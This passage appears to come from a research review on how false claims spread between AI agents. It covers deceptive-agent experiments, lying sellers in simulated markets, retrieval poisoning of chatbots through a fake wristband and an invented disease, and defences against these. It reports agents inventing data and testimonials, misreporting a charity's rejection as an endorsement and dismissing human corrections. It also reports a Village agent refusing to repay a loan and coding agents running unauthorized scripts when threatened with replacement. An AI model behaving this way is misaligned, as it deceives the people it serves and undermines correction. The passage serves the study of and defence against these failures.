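Agents can also have trouble knowing which fact to send. In another test, one agent had a service manual and another had the error code to look up. When the agent with the code named it first, both Qwen models answered all 100 cases correctly. When the agent with the manual had to send entries without knowing the code, within a 64-token limit, they answered 74 correctly. But agents don't always ask for what they need. In 32 of 50 exchanges, the Gemma agent with the code didn't mention it.

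### The moved turnip

The agents in these experiments are honest, so the best advice for them is to share more and listen to each other. In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when one agent exploits the others' willingness to share and listen. They wrote 120 stories in which characters move an object from place to place. Five agents running the same model each play a character and know only what that character saw.

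In one story, a turnip starts in a green pantry. Amelia moves it to a blue box, Hannah moves it to a green bottle, and Lucas puts it back in the pantry.

| Agent | What the agent saw | Where it last saw the turnip |
|---|---|---|
| Amelia | Pantry to box | Box |
| Ella | Turnip in the pantry at the start; pantry to box | Box |
| Mason | Turnip in the pantry at the start; box to bottle | Bottle |
| Hannah | Box to bottle; bottle to pantry | Pantry |
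| Lucas | Bottle to pantry | Pantry |

No agent can answer alone. Even Lucas, who saw the last move, doesn't know that it was the last. But if Ella, Mason and Lucas combine their accounts, the three moves fit together in only one order, with each starting where the previous one ended, and the last ends in the pantry. The rules forbid agents from assuming moves that nobody reported, so the group can find the turnip even without Hannah.

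Yan and colleagues ran every story twice for each model, once with five honest agents and once with a deceptive agent. In the turnip story, the deceptive agent is Hannah, who knows where the turnip is but claims that it was later moved back into the bottle. A third of the stories use an invented move like this one. In another third, the deceptive agent claims to have watched for longer than it did, so that an old sighting looks like the latest one. In the rest, it claims that a true but outdated message arrived after the final move.

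The agents first voted privately on the basis of what they had seen. They voted again after reading everyone's testimony, and once more after each of three rounds of public discussion. They could also vote "unknown". The researchers left Hannah's vote out of both versions and counted a majority when at least three of the other four agents agreed. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.5 each completed all 120 stories, which gave 360 runs per condition:

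| Final result | All agents honest | One agent deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Majority for the true location | 72.5% | 14.2% |
| Majority for the false location | 4.4% | 43.3% |
| No consensus | 22.5% | 42.2% |

Grok did best when every agent was honest and worst when one agent lied, and its rate of correct majorities fell by 79 percentage points between the two conditions. Grok more often failed to reach a consensus, while DeepSeek's errors were mostly votes for the false location.

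### What the honest agents could have known

The fall from 72.5% to 14.2% overstates how gullible the agents were. Under the rules, at most one participant may be unreliable, and Yan and colleagues built every deceptive story so that exactly two consistent accounts remain. Either Hannah is unreliable and the turnip is in the pantry, or Lucas is unreliable and it is in the bottle. Amelia, Ella and Mason can't check Lucas's testimony directly because nobody else saw the turnip return to the pantry. Unless they have another reason to trust one of the two, they should vote "unknown".

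Only Lucas can rule out the second possibility, because he knows his account is true. Four perfect reasoners would therefore cast one vote for the pantry and three for "unknown", which the study counts as no consensus. The rise in majorities for the false location, from 4.4% to 43.3%, is better evidence of a failure, because those groups chose an answer that their evidence did not justify.

The models also did little or no reasoning before they answered, because Yan and colleagues set the reasoning effort to low for GPT-5.5 and Grok and switched it off for DeepSeek. Putting the moves in order takes several steps, so more reasoning might well raise the 72.5% for honest groups. In the lookup tests by Chu and Shen, for example, a Qwen model given a table of 1,024 entries answered 22 of 25 questions correctly with a small reasoning allowance and all 25 with a larger one. More reasoning might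 also help agents notice that two accounts fit the evidence, but Amelia, Ella and Mason could not have used it to work out which of the two witnesses was lying.

### How the false testimony spread

Most of the gap in accuracy between honest groups and groups with a deceptive agent appeared before discussion began. After the agents read the testimony, about 62% of honest groups had a correct majority, compared with 12% of groups with a deceptive agent. Discussion raised this share by 11 percentage points in honest groups but by only 2 in groups with a deceptive agent. In the groups with a deceptive agent, it also raised the share with a majority for the false location from 27.5% to 43.3%.

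Discussion thus helped honest groups and harmed deceived ones. The second vote is a useful baseline because each agent had read all the testimony but had not yet discussed it. However, no group voted three more times without talking, so some of the later change may come from agents reconsidering the same evidence.

To see how the false location gained support, Yan and colleagues examined the public statements of the three agents that had not seen the final move (Amelia, Ella and Mason in the turnip story). Of these statements, 70.7% endorsed the location in the deceptive agent's testimony and 25.4% endorsed the location in the honest witness's. The agents referred to the two testimonies about equally often. Unlike in HiddenBench, the decisive fact had come up, and the groups failed because most agents didn't accept it.

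The design may explain part of this preference. In every story, one or two honest agents last saw the object at the false location. Mason truthfully reports last seeing the turnip in the bottle, so Hannah's lie appears to have a second witness, while Lucas has none. Mason's sighting is independent of Hannah's claim but out of date. An agent that simply counts the latest sightings will choose the bottle.

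The researchers also measured how far each testimony travelled. A message that cites the original testimony has a chain length of one, a message that cites that message has a chain length of two, and so on. In the third round, among agents whose messages carried only one of the two testimonies, the average chain length was 2.66 for the false testimony and 1.33 for the true one.

Agents were also more likely to take up the false testimony than the true one. Of the agents whose first-round messages carried only the true testimony, 83% had taken up the false one by the second round, compared with 38% of those that started with the false one and took up the true one. Fewer than 45% of the agents that carried both testimonies voted for the true location.

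### When the deceptive agent leaves

In a further test with GPT-5.5, the key agent submitted its testimony and left before the discussion. When its testimony contained nothing relevant, the other four agents reached a correct majority in 93 of 120 runs (77.5%). When its testimony was false, the rate was about 31%, or 46.7 percentage points lower, even though the agent was not there to defend it.

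In the last round, 273 honest agents still cited the absent agent's false testimony, and 197 of them endorsed the location it gave. Yan and colleagues conclude that honest agents can keep a falsehood going by themselves. They are probably right, but the original testimony also stayed on a board that every agent could read throughout the discussion, much as the attacker's messages stayed in the saved chats in Ju and colleagues' study.

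Of the types of lie, invented moves did the most damage, while false claims about how long an agent had watched mainly left groups without a consensus. Groups recovered most often from misdated messages. This order held whether the deceptive agent stayed or left.

### Trusting a lone witness

A group with a hidden profile has to listen when one member contradicts the rest, and a deceptive agent exploits that willingness to listen. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports one experiment on hidden profiles and another on deceptive agents, both using its Claude models.

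In the first experiment, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates or two properties, in 400 runs per model. The facts they shared favoured the worse option, and each agent also held facts of its own. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups running the other models did so in 17% to 36% of runs, worse than the 50% expected by chance, although single agents with all the facts were right almost every time.

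Anthropic found that more intelligent models perform better on this test, whereas Li and colleagues found that neither a model's size nor its skill at individual reasoning reliably predicted success. These results are compatible because Anthropic tested only its own models, and one of them accounts for most of the improvement.

The second experiment tested whether an agent can detect a liar. The agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of several routes to take, using reports from four scouts. The scouts followed a script, and one lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent, but the scouts' reports overlapped, so honest scouts would eventually contradict the lies. Mythos 5 stayed close to 85% accuracy as the rate of lying increased, while Sonnet models, a smaller line of Claude models, fell to 62%.

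Anthropic argues that these two failures call for opposite remedies. An agent that becomes more sceptical of everyone will dismiss the lone colleague who has the decisive fact, and one that becomes more open will believe the liar. Anthropic did not test this by making the same model more or less sceptical, but simple arithmetic supports the argument. Suppose an agent reads 100 reports that contradict its group, half of them true, and accepts a fraction a of them without being able to tell which are which. It wrongly rejects 50(1 − a) true reports and wrongly accepts 50a false ones:

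errors = 50(1 − a) + 50a = 50

The total is the same for any value of a. If the agent can partly tell the reports apart, and accepts 80% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones, it makes 25 errors: it rejects 10 true reports and accepts 15 false ones. Mythos 5 did well in both experiments, which suggests that better judgement can reduce both kinds of error at once.

Anthropic points out that human institutions make trust conditional. Courts, for example, discount testimony from interested parties but protect a lone witness. The agents in the turnip story have nothing comparable. Hannah and Lucas both give first-hand accounts in the same format, and neither has a track record, so advice to be more trusting or more sceptical would apply equally to both. To decide between them, Amelia, Ella and Mason would need another witness, some knowledge of who had been reliable before, or permission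 to look in the pantry.

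## Simulated negotiations and markets

In the turnip story, Hannah lied only because her instructions required it. In a market, a seller that overstates its costs or a restaurant that invents an award makes money if the other side accepts the claim. *PieArena* (2026), a test of negotiating agents, counts three kinds of statement as lies: invented facts or authorities ("my boss said X"), false claims about the speaker's own budget or alternatives, and false claims about the rules. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found that some models, especially o4-mini, made up alternatives to the deal while bargaining.

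### Why free claims carry little weight

Economists call a message cheap talk if it is free to send, non-binding, and impossible to verify. In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a listener can learn from such messages when the speaker and listener want different things.

A seller gains from saying "the usual price is 95" whether or not that is true, so the statement is not evidence of the usual price, and a careful buyer ignores it. A warranty, by contrast, is evidence that a car is sound, because it costs the seller much more if the car is faulty.

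Cheap talk can still carry some information if the two sides' interests are close enough. In Crawford and Sobel's best-known example, the speaker knows a number between 0 and 1 and the listener has to guess it, but the speaker wants the guess to be too high by a fixed amount. If that amount is 0.1, the speaker can credibly convey only whether the number is above or below 0.3. If it is 0.25 or more, the speaker can convey nothing. A buyer and a seller negotiating only over price have completely opposed interests, so the buyer has no reason to believe an unsupported figure.

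### What a false claim can cost

Suppose that an item costs the seller 60, is worth 100 to the buyer, and usually sells for 80. A trade at any price in between creates a total gain of 40, and at the usual price each side gets half. If the buyer accepts a false usual price of 95 and pays it, the seller gets 35 and the buyer 5. Other lies can destroy the gain instead of shifting it:

| Situation | Price | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Total |
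|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer knows the usual price | 80 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Buyer accepts a false usual price | 95 | 35 | 5 | 40 |
| Seller hides a defect, and the item is worth only 50 to the buyer | 80 | 20 | −30 | −10 |
| Seller claims a cost of 105, and the buyer walks away | No trade | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An experimenter who recorded only the number of deals or the total gain would miss the false usual price, because it leaves the total unchanged.

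*Who Should Know What?* (2026) describes a negotiation that failed after a false cost claim. The seller, Claude Sonnet 5, had a cost of 22.4, and the item was worth 26.6 to the buyer, GPT-5.1. The buyer's offers were above the seller's cost, but the seller claimed they were below it, and the buyer used this claim in its own reasoning. The seller then rejected a final offer of 26, which would have given it a gain of 3.6 and the buyer 0.6. This is a single transcript chosen as an illustration, so it isn't evidence of how often such failures happen.

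### False credentials in Magentic Marketplace

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft Research in which assistant agents buy for customers and service agents sell for businesses. An assistant can search for businesses, exchange messages with them, receive proposals and pay. The businesses are invented Mexican restaurants and contractors, up to 300 of them for 100 customers. A customer might want a plate of flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The benefit to the customer is

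U = V × F − P

where P is the price, V is twice the average price of the requested items, and F is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't. A customer who pays for a meal at a restaurant without the outdoor seating therefore loses the whole price.

To test manipulation, the team added false claims to business descriptions. Some restaurants claimed a Michelin listing and a nomination for a James Beard award, an American restaurant prize. Others claimed 50,000 satisfied customers and the top rating in the city, or warned of food poisoning at nearby restaurants. The study also tested hidden instructions (prompt injection), which are a separate problem.

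Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by the false claims, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B paid more to businesses that made false claims. GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B were especially susceptible to false credentials and claims of popularity. Qwen3-14B paid these businesses very little, but only because it rarely managed to pay anyone.

A model could resist the false claims in this test without recognising that they were false. The assistants' instructions were to find the cheapest business that met all the requirements, and a Michelin listing has no bearing on that. A model that considered only the menu, amenities and price would have done well. None of the tests falsified the facts that determine the customer's benefit, such as whether a restaurant has outdoor seating.

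An assistant could expose a false "usual price" by comparing several offers, but these assistants rarely did. In a separate test, they chose the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and market. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage.

### Newer models and dishonest sellers

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) tested newer models in a different market, where twelve sellers offered used cars to twelve buyers over 50 rounds. One deceptive agent controlled three, six or nine of the seller accounts and described poor cars as better ones. A poor car was worth $5,000 to a buyer, so a buyer that paid $30,000 for one described as good lost $25,000. Buyers saw up to five listings at a time, with each seller's rating, and remembered their own recent purchases. When an account's rating fell too low, the deceptive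 agent replaced it with a new account that had a good rating.

The buyers were Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Whichever model was buying, three fraudulent accounts together received less than 5% of the market's revenue. Nine received 10% to 17%, although they made up three quarters of the sellers. The buyers thus avoided most of the fraudulent cars. They also made about six bids per round instead of ten, though by then there were fewer honest sellers to buy from.

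*Agent Bazaar* also measured what the buyers gained or lost. When Gemini played the buyers and six seller accounts were fraudulent, the buyers lost heavily overall. Their total rose to nearly zero when their instructions included a warning about misleading sellers and an explanation of how to compare a car's price with its claimed quality. But the total includes both losses from false descriptions and ordinary overpaying. Typical prices for a poor car went up to $9,000, so a buyer could overpay by $4,000 even when the description was honest.

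Buyers did much worse when the listings were their only source of information. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, simulated a market based on real product catalogues, in which competing agents wrote their own listings. Even when sellers were instructed to be honest, 63% to 80% of the features they added under competitive pressure had no basis in the product's record. The team then showed buyer models an honest listing and the same listing padded with invented features. GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the padded version at least 95% of the time, and Llama-3.3-70B almost always did. Gemma-3-27B chose it 80% of the time with one invented feature and more often with several.

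Yang and colleagues compare these rates with the 50% expected by chance, which is the right baseline for a buyer that gives no weight to sellers' claims about added features. A buyer with no reason to doubt the listings would sensibly prefer the product with more features, just as a single model may sensibly accept a well-written document about an unfamiliar event. The used-car buyers could check ratings and past purchases for signs of deception, which may explain much of the difference between the two studies, although the models also differed.

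### Bargaining with a misleading opponent

An experimenter could measure how much a false claim costs a negotiator by running the same negotiation with and without the claim and comparing the prices. The available bargaining studies don't quite do this, so there is very little direct evidence on whether negotiation makes agents more likely to accept false facts, or on how much money they lose when they accept them.

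In the most informative study, *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), two copies of a model bargained over everyday goods, such as a kilogram of rice. In each of up to six rounds, both sides sent a message and a price at the same time. If the buyer offered at least what the seller asked, they traded at the midpoint of the two prices. If they never agreed, both got nothing. In some runs, one side was given both the seller's minimum and the buyer's maximum, while the other was given only its own limit and a range for its opponent's.

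The team tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and had GPT-5.2 rate the conversations from 0 to 4. The informed agents averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 for honesty, where 1 means "misleading but technically true". The uninformed agents averaged between 2.3 and 2.7 for credulity, where 2 means an agent weighs claims critically and 3 means it tends to trust them.

Yet the uninformed side got the better deal. Uninformed buyers received 58% to 70% of the gain, and uninformed sellers 62% to 68%. In the earlier example, such a buyer would pay about 72 to 77 instead of 80. Miceli-Barone and colleagues attribute this to the opening offers. About two thirds of the time, the uninformed agent opened with a price beyond its opponent's true limit, which worked like a tough bargaining position. The informed agent asked for less and conceded more than it did when both sides knew everything.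 The uninformed agents also had a reliable price range to bargain from, which a buyer facing an unfamiliar product may lack.

The researchers also had GPT-5.2 agents exchange only prices, without messages. This cut the uninformed buyer's advantage roughly in half, so on balance the conversation had helped the buyer even though the seller was misleading it. The uninformed seller's advantage hardly changed. Removing the messages also removed the buyer's arguments and anything true the seller wrote, so these results don't prove that false claims are harmless.

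Talk does not consistently favour one side in other negotiations either. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between a buyer with private information about demand and a seller without it, using nine models from three companies. Limiting the agents to numerical offers changed how they divided the gain, but which side got more as a result depended on which company made the models.

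Buyers did lose money to a seller trained for profit. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, as the seller, rewarding it only for its share of the gain, and left the buyer untrained. With one of two training methods, the price rose by 47% of the gain (about 19 in the earlier example), which put the average price above what the goods were worth to the buyer. The trained sellers' honesty scores also fell by up to 0.72 points.

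False facts probably did not cause these losses. Every buyer knew its own limit, and no claim about the seller's cost could make paying more than that worthwhile. Miceli-Barone and colleagues attribute the trained sellers' results mainly to aggressive offers. The messages still had some effect, because without them the share of negotiations ending in a deal fell from 63% to 2.5% in one condition.

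Agents can also accept a bad price simply because they are inconsistent. In another transcript from *Who Should Know What?*, a Claude Sonnet 5 buyer accepted a price of 55 for something worth 41.4 to it, even though it wrote in its explanation that the result was negative. A safeguard in the experiment blocked the trade. A study that counted every loss-making deal as a successful deception would therefore overstate the effect of false claims.

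*Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) gives a more direct comparison, but it measures approvals rather than prices. One agent tried to get another's approval by deception. The second agent approved in 40% to 44% of conversations that contained a false claim and in 27% of those without one. However, the first agent chose whether to lie, so the two sets of conversations may differ in other ways. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to take part in 69% of its conversations, and an agent that refuses to deceive probably also argues less for approval. A fairer test would add or remove one false sentence and leave the rest of the conversation unchanged.

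### Giving in without being deceived

An agent may also do what a counterpart wants without accepting anything false. The company AE Studio reported a preliminary experiment in November 2026 in which agents could ask for help on a message board. The agents posted a secret in 2% of trials on an ordinary board and in 15% of trials on a board where other agents set conditions for helping. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* that coding agents ran untrusted scripts twice as often when told they would be replaced if they failed.

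The agents on the second board faced a demand, which an agent could meet while knowing exactly what it was giving away. The increase from 2% to 15% is evidence that a counterpart's conditions can change what agents do, but not that the same agents would have believed a false price.

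## Observations of AI systems in public use

In public use, nobody chooses in advance which false claims a system will encounter, or runs a second system that never encounters them. A documented case can show that a failure happens, but not how often, because journalists and researchers report the falsehoods that systems accepted and rarely hear of the ones that systems ignored. Without a comparison to an agent working alone, a documented case also can't show that collaboration caused the failure.

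### A wristband that does not exist

On 15 March 2026, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV exposed a trade in planted AI recommendations on its annual consumer rights show, the 3·15 Gala. For the programme, an industry insider made up a smart wristband, the Apollo-9, with "quantum-entanglement sensors", and promoted it with generative engine optimisation (GEO), the practice of writing web content so that AI models will find and repeat it. China Media Project's *AI Poisoning* (2026) reports that the GEO software, Liqing, was openly on sale on a Chinese shopping site.

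The account by 机器之心 gives the steps in order:

1. The insider used the software to write promotional articles about the wristband and publish them online.
2. Two hours later, a chatbot could describe the wristband, citing articles published that day.
3. The insider added forged expert reviews, industry rankings and customer reviews.
4. Two chatbots then placed the Apollo-9 near the top when asked to recommend a smart health wristband.

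China Media Project puts the unprompted recommendations three days after the first articles. These are more serious than answers about the Apollo-9 because a chatbot asked about it by name can find only the planted pages, while one asked to recommend a wristband can choose among many real products. Some reports merge the two steps. For example, *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (Cheng, 2026) reports that two models recommended the wristband within hours.

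Two hours is too short to retrain a model, so the first answer must have come from retrieval. The Chinese press still calls the practice "data poisoning", a term that usually refers to training data. Cheng reports that Alibaba said such tools did not affect the core reasoning of its Qwen model. Even if that is true, users could still get a false recommendation, because a model can reason normally from a false page. ByteDance said that its chatbot, Doubao, was unaffected. TechRepublic's *China Probe* points out that CCTV did not name the two chatbots, so outsiders can't check either company's statement against the broadcast.

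This did not require agents to communicate with each other. Similarly, in the simulated web that Yu and colleagues built, a forged article was enough to mislead a model working alone.

Some users still received the recommendation a day after the broadcast, according to The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026), but most chatbots later answered that the product was not real. The blogger aritang reports that a video maker repeated the attack with a different invented product the day after the broadcast and it worked again, so the corrected answers don't show that the chatbots had become better at detecting forgeries. In aritang's account, the answers about the Apollo-9 improved because news coverage of the hoax had become the main material on the subject. The companies may also have blocked the name, but either remedy depends on somebody first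 exposing each product.

Businesses pay for similar services. The Star describes a boiler manufacturer in Qingdao that bought a six-month GEO package and appeared at the top when users asked AI assistants for boiler brands. A market research firm put China's GEO industry at almost 35 billion yuan (US$5.1 billion) in 2025. That figure doesn't measure how much false material the industry produces, because GEO also includes legitimate work such as rewriting genuine articles.

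### An invented disease

In early 2024, the medical researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström and colleagues at the University of Gothenburg published two blog posts and two preprints (papers released before peer review) about bixonimania, an invented eye condition supposedly linked to screen use. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* lists some of the clues from which any careful reader could have spotted the falsehood. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", the authors thank colleagues at the Starship Enterprise, and at least one paper contains the sentence "This entire paper is made up."

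In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot described bixonimania as a "relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit it. Some of these answers were to questions that named the disease, and others were to questions about discoloured eyelids.

In *MisBelief*, false evidence had little effect until another model removed the signs that it was false, so it is surprising that preprints full of jokes influenced the chatbots' answers at all. The chatbots may have retrieved only chunks that listed symptoms and contained none of the jokes. The newsletter aicentral instead attributes the answers to training on the preprints. The published answers alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

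The false disease also entered the peer-reviewed literature. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers in India cited the preprints as genuine in a paper in *Cureus*, which the journal later retracted. Before the retraction, a chatbot searching for the disease could have found what looked like independent confirmation. The preprint server has removed both preprints.

Corrections to the chatbots' answers were less reliable. In 2026, ChatGPT told the journal *Nature* that bixonimania was probably a made-up or fringe label, but a few days later it again described it as a real disease, according to Futurism. Nobody has established how many patients received such an answer. A widely shared claim that ChatGPT had diagnosed 40 million people is wrong; aicentral traced the number to OpenAI's estimate of all health-related queries in a day.

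### The AI Village

The AI Village offers a detailed public record of agents that talk to each other. AI Digest, a research initiative, has run it since April 2025. Agents based on models from several companies pursue open-ended goals. Each has its own computer, internet access and memory, and they share a group chat that the public can read.

*What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, the project's own review by Tekofsky, reports that OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts while the agents were organising a live event in spring 2025. All the other agents accepted that the list existed, and the group lost more than eight hours to it. Nobody had planted the claim. When o3 couldn't find the data it needed, it often made up plausible placeholders and later treated them as real. People could still write in the chat then, but Tekofsky attributes the spread of the claim to the agents'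 habit of agreeing with one another.

A second case began with a true message, after AI Digest had closed the chat to the public. The agents had built a tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits, and they emailed charities to promote it. Only Heifer International replied, turning the tool down in separate messages to Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, Sonnet told the others that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool, and called this "social proof". Other agents repeated and exaggerated the claim in their own emails, until Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had fully adopted the tool. Opus had the rejection in its notes, next to Sonnet's claim, and still wrote that Heifer was deploying the tool globally.

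The later agents thus acted on the false claim and passed it on to people outside the project. They may have made false claims even without Sonnet's message, though. When the same agents promoted a word game, they invented users and testimonials without a misleading claim from a colleague. For instance, Haiku claimed that major healthcare organisations had deployed the game. Sonnet's message can still explain why several agents named the same charity.

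Human correction does not always work. *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, an outside observer's account by Kozobarich, describes agents that spent a day looking for a document they had hallucinated. When people told them it didn't exist, the agents interpreted the correction as gaslighting and treated the logs of their search as evidence that the document was real. In *The Best Lack All Conviction*, a user describes the opposite error. A Village agent misread a website's comment button and then "confirmed" that its genuine reply to a reader was a hallucination.

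AI Digest set up a game of deliberate deception in which each agent rolled a virtual die every day and, on a one, had to hide a reference to an egg in shared code. According to AI Digest's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?*, only Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 deceived the others, each on its second attempt. Kozobarich writes that Sonnet 4.5 accidentally admitted in the group chat that it was the saboteur, then denied the admission. Opus 4.6 produced the timestamped log, but other agents began to doubt it, and the agent that had first noticed the admission apologised. A confident denial therefore outweighed a record that the agents could check. However, they knew that the rules required some of them to deceive, which may have made them unusually quick to doubt evidence.

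Outside the game, stated intent to deceive was rare. AI Digest searched 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intention to fabricate something and then did so. The search misses deception that an agent never writes down, and it doesn't count honest errors like the contact list.

Tekofsky calls the Village's events "existence proofs" rather than controlled measurements. The Village has one copy of each model, with one accumulated memory, so another run might have gone differently. AI Digest has also let single agents attempt a few of the Village's goals, and they were typically about as effective as the whole group. That comparison covers task success, not how many false claims the agents accepted.

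*The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) describes a related case from OpenAI's own testing, in which agents passed one another a false belief about how their work would be scored, and some acted on it.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026, is far larger than the Village, but it is much harder to tell who wrote each post. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) cites security researchers who found that about 17,000 human accounts ran the site's claimed 1.5 million agents. A security flaw also let people post as any agent.

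Li tried to separate the two kinds of author by timing. The software behind the agents wakes them at regular intervals, so irregular posting suggests that a person is prompting them. For each of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li calculated

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

Of the accounts, 15.3% counted as autonomous (values below 0.5) and 54.8% as human-influenced (values above 1), with the rest in between. None of six widely reported phenomena, such as the agents' invented religion, clearly began with an autonomous account.

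The classification is less reliable than these figures suggest. Li's main check uses a 44-hour shutdown, after which irregular accounts returned first. Li says this happened because every agent needed a person to log it in again, but elsewhere contradicts this by attributing a rise in regular accounts after the shutdown to their not needing such help. Still, the security flaw alone is reason enough not to assume that a false story on Moltbook came from an agent.

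10a Labs (2026), in *When Agents Talk*, classified 228,684 Moltbook posts with a language model and labelled 18.28% of them harmful. Most of these were "manipulative" (12.88% of all posts), a category that 10a Labs warns may be too broad. Only 1.48% were malicious posts, such as scams and attempts to steal login details. These percentages measure what agents could have read, not what they accepted, and a post can be harmful without containing a false fact.

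Security researchers at Zenity Labs posted links on Moltbook and recorded which agents followed them. Hundreds did, and other agents posted their own versions of the content, according to The Decoder's *Moltbook, the thriving social network for AI agents*. So material can pass between accounts on the site and lead agents to act. But an agent can open a link without accepting any factual claim, so the test is more relevant to prompt injection than to false facts.

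Other evidence suggests that Moltbook agents have little lasting influence on each other. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that agents barely changed their behaviour in response to votes and comments, according to The Decoder's *Moltbook's alleged AI civilization is just a massive void*. The study assumes that no humans take part, which Li's evidence contradicts. The two results are compatible, since an agent can fetch a page once and go on posting as before. None of these studies followed a false fact from one agent to the next and checked whether the second agent accepted it.

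### Losses

None of these published cases includes a documented loss caused by a false fact that someone deliberately spread between agents. The closest is a loan in the AI Village in August 2026, which an outside viewer reconstructed from the recordings (floomf2653, in *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*).

Claude Opus 4.6 had borrowed mana, the virtual currency of the prediction site Manifold Markets. On 6 August, the day before the loan was due, the agent was considering selling its holdings at a loss to pay it back. Then somebody hacked its account and sent most of its mana away. As users kept asking for repayment, another agent, GLM-5.2, warned the group of a "coordinated 3-party pressure campaign". About half an hour later, Opus 4.6 added an instruction to its memory to ignore all pressure about the loan. The next day it refused to repay the rest, even if somebody gave it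 the full amount.

The viewer argues that many of the messages came from users who only wanted the agent to keep its word, and that GLM-5.2 wrongly described a debt as an attack. The order of events fits this. But the hack was real, people wrote the messages that the agents misjudged, and Opus 4.6 also objected that repaying would use up most of its balance. GLM-5.2 seems to have been mistaken rather than deceptive, so the case shows how a colleague's false interpretation, rather than a planted fact, may cost a third party money.

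The lack of a documented loss is only weak evidence that such losses don't occur. Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that true multi-agent systems were "still in their infancy", so there have been few opportunities for them to occur. Most companies also keep their agents' messages private. A customer who loses money on a bad recommendation sees only the final answer, and can't tell whether the false fact came from a web page, came from another agent or was invented by the model.

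## Tests of defences

Chatbots began to reject the Apollo-9 wristband only after a television programme exposed it. A group of agents needs a defence that works before anyone knows which claim is false. Developers can change how each agent reads information, inspect messages between agents, or add a monitor for the whole group.

A test of a defence should include true corrections that the agent ought to accept, because an agent that never revises its answers would resist every falsehood. It should also include false claims written to get past that particular defence, since a real attacker may know about it.

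### A one-sentence warning

In the MINT debates, Becker and colleagues added one sentence to every agent's instructions to warn that any extra information given to participants might be wrong, and to tell agents to check it against their own knowledge and the task before relying on it. The sentence appeared at every turn and again when the agents voted, and it required no extra calls to the model.

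The warning helped most when all three agents had read the false passage. It then raised accuracy in eight of the nine combinations of model and task, by up to 18 percentage points under voting and 28 under consensus. The exception was Llama on the factual questions (CWQ). Even the best result was only a partial recovery, since the false passages had lowered debate accuracy by 14 to 47 points. When only one agent had read the false passage, the warning added 6 to 10 points on WinoGrande and for GPT-OSS on ETHICS. In the other combinations, the two agents that had not read it usually won the vote anyway, so the warning made little difference.

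Becker and colleagues also tested the warning with true passages and with no passage. Under voting, accuracy changed by between −6 and +3 points, and none of these changes was statistically significant. However, each comparison used only 98 to 148 questions and a single run, which is too few to rule out a small real loss. If the warning adds g points when the information is false and costs l points when it is true, it pays off on average when the share of false cases, f, is large enough:

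f > l / (g + l)

If the warning produces a gain of 18 when the information is false and a loss of 6 when it is true, more than a quarter of cases would have to involve false information for the warning to help overall. With a loss of 1, about 5% would be enough. A developer whose agents mostly read reliable documents would therefore want a much larger test with true passages before concluding that the warning does no harm.

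The warning can't help an agent check a claim that its stored knowledge doesn't cover, such as a particular patient's laboratory result. Also, no one wrote the passages to get around the warning. An attacker who expected it could add that an administrator had already verified the information, a tactic that worked very well in *From Spark to Fire*.

### Training agents to resist and to accept

In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2025) train the model instead of instructing it. Becker and colleagues summarise the aim as a model that resists harmful persuasion but still accepts helpful corrections.

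The balance matters because of what training rewards. Suppose that a share q of the challenges in the training examples are correct, and that the model accepts a fraction a of the correct challenges and a fraction b of the false ones. It then responds properly with probability

qa + (1 − q)(1 − b)

If every challenge is false, q is zero, and a model that rejects everything gets a perfect score. This is roughly what happened when Xu and colleagues trained Llama only on examples of resistance. If half the challenges are correct, always rejecting and always accepting both score 50%, and the model can do better only by telling correct challenges from false ones. Correct and false challenges must also be hard to tell apart by tone, because if every false challenge is pushy and every correct one polite, the model may learn to judge tone instead of accuracy.

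This is consistent with Anthropic's argument that neither more trust nor more scepticism helps both honest groups and deceived ones. Unlike a warning, training requires access to the model's weights. It also can't help an agent choose between two claims that look equally good and that the agent can't check.

### Warnings about the purpose of evidence

Wan and colleagues, whose MisBelief test showed how polished evidence changes a model's ratings, propose a defence called Deceptive Intent Shielding. They reason that the purpose of such evidence is easy to recognise even when its details are hard to refute. A second model, the analyst, reads the claim and a piece of evidence and explains how the evidence might change people's beliefs. The model being protected then reads this explanation and a warning before it reads the evidence.

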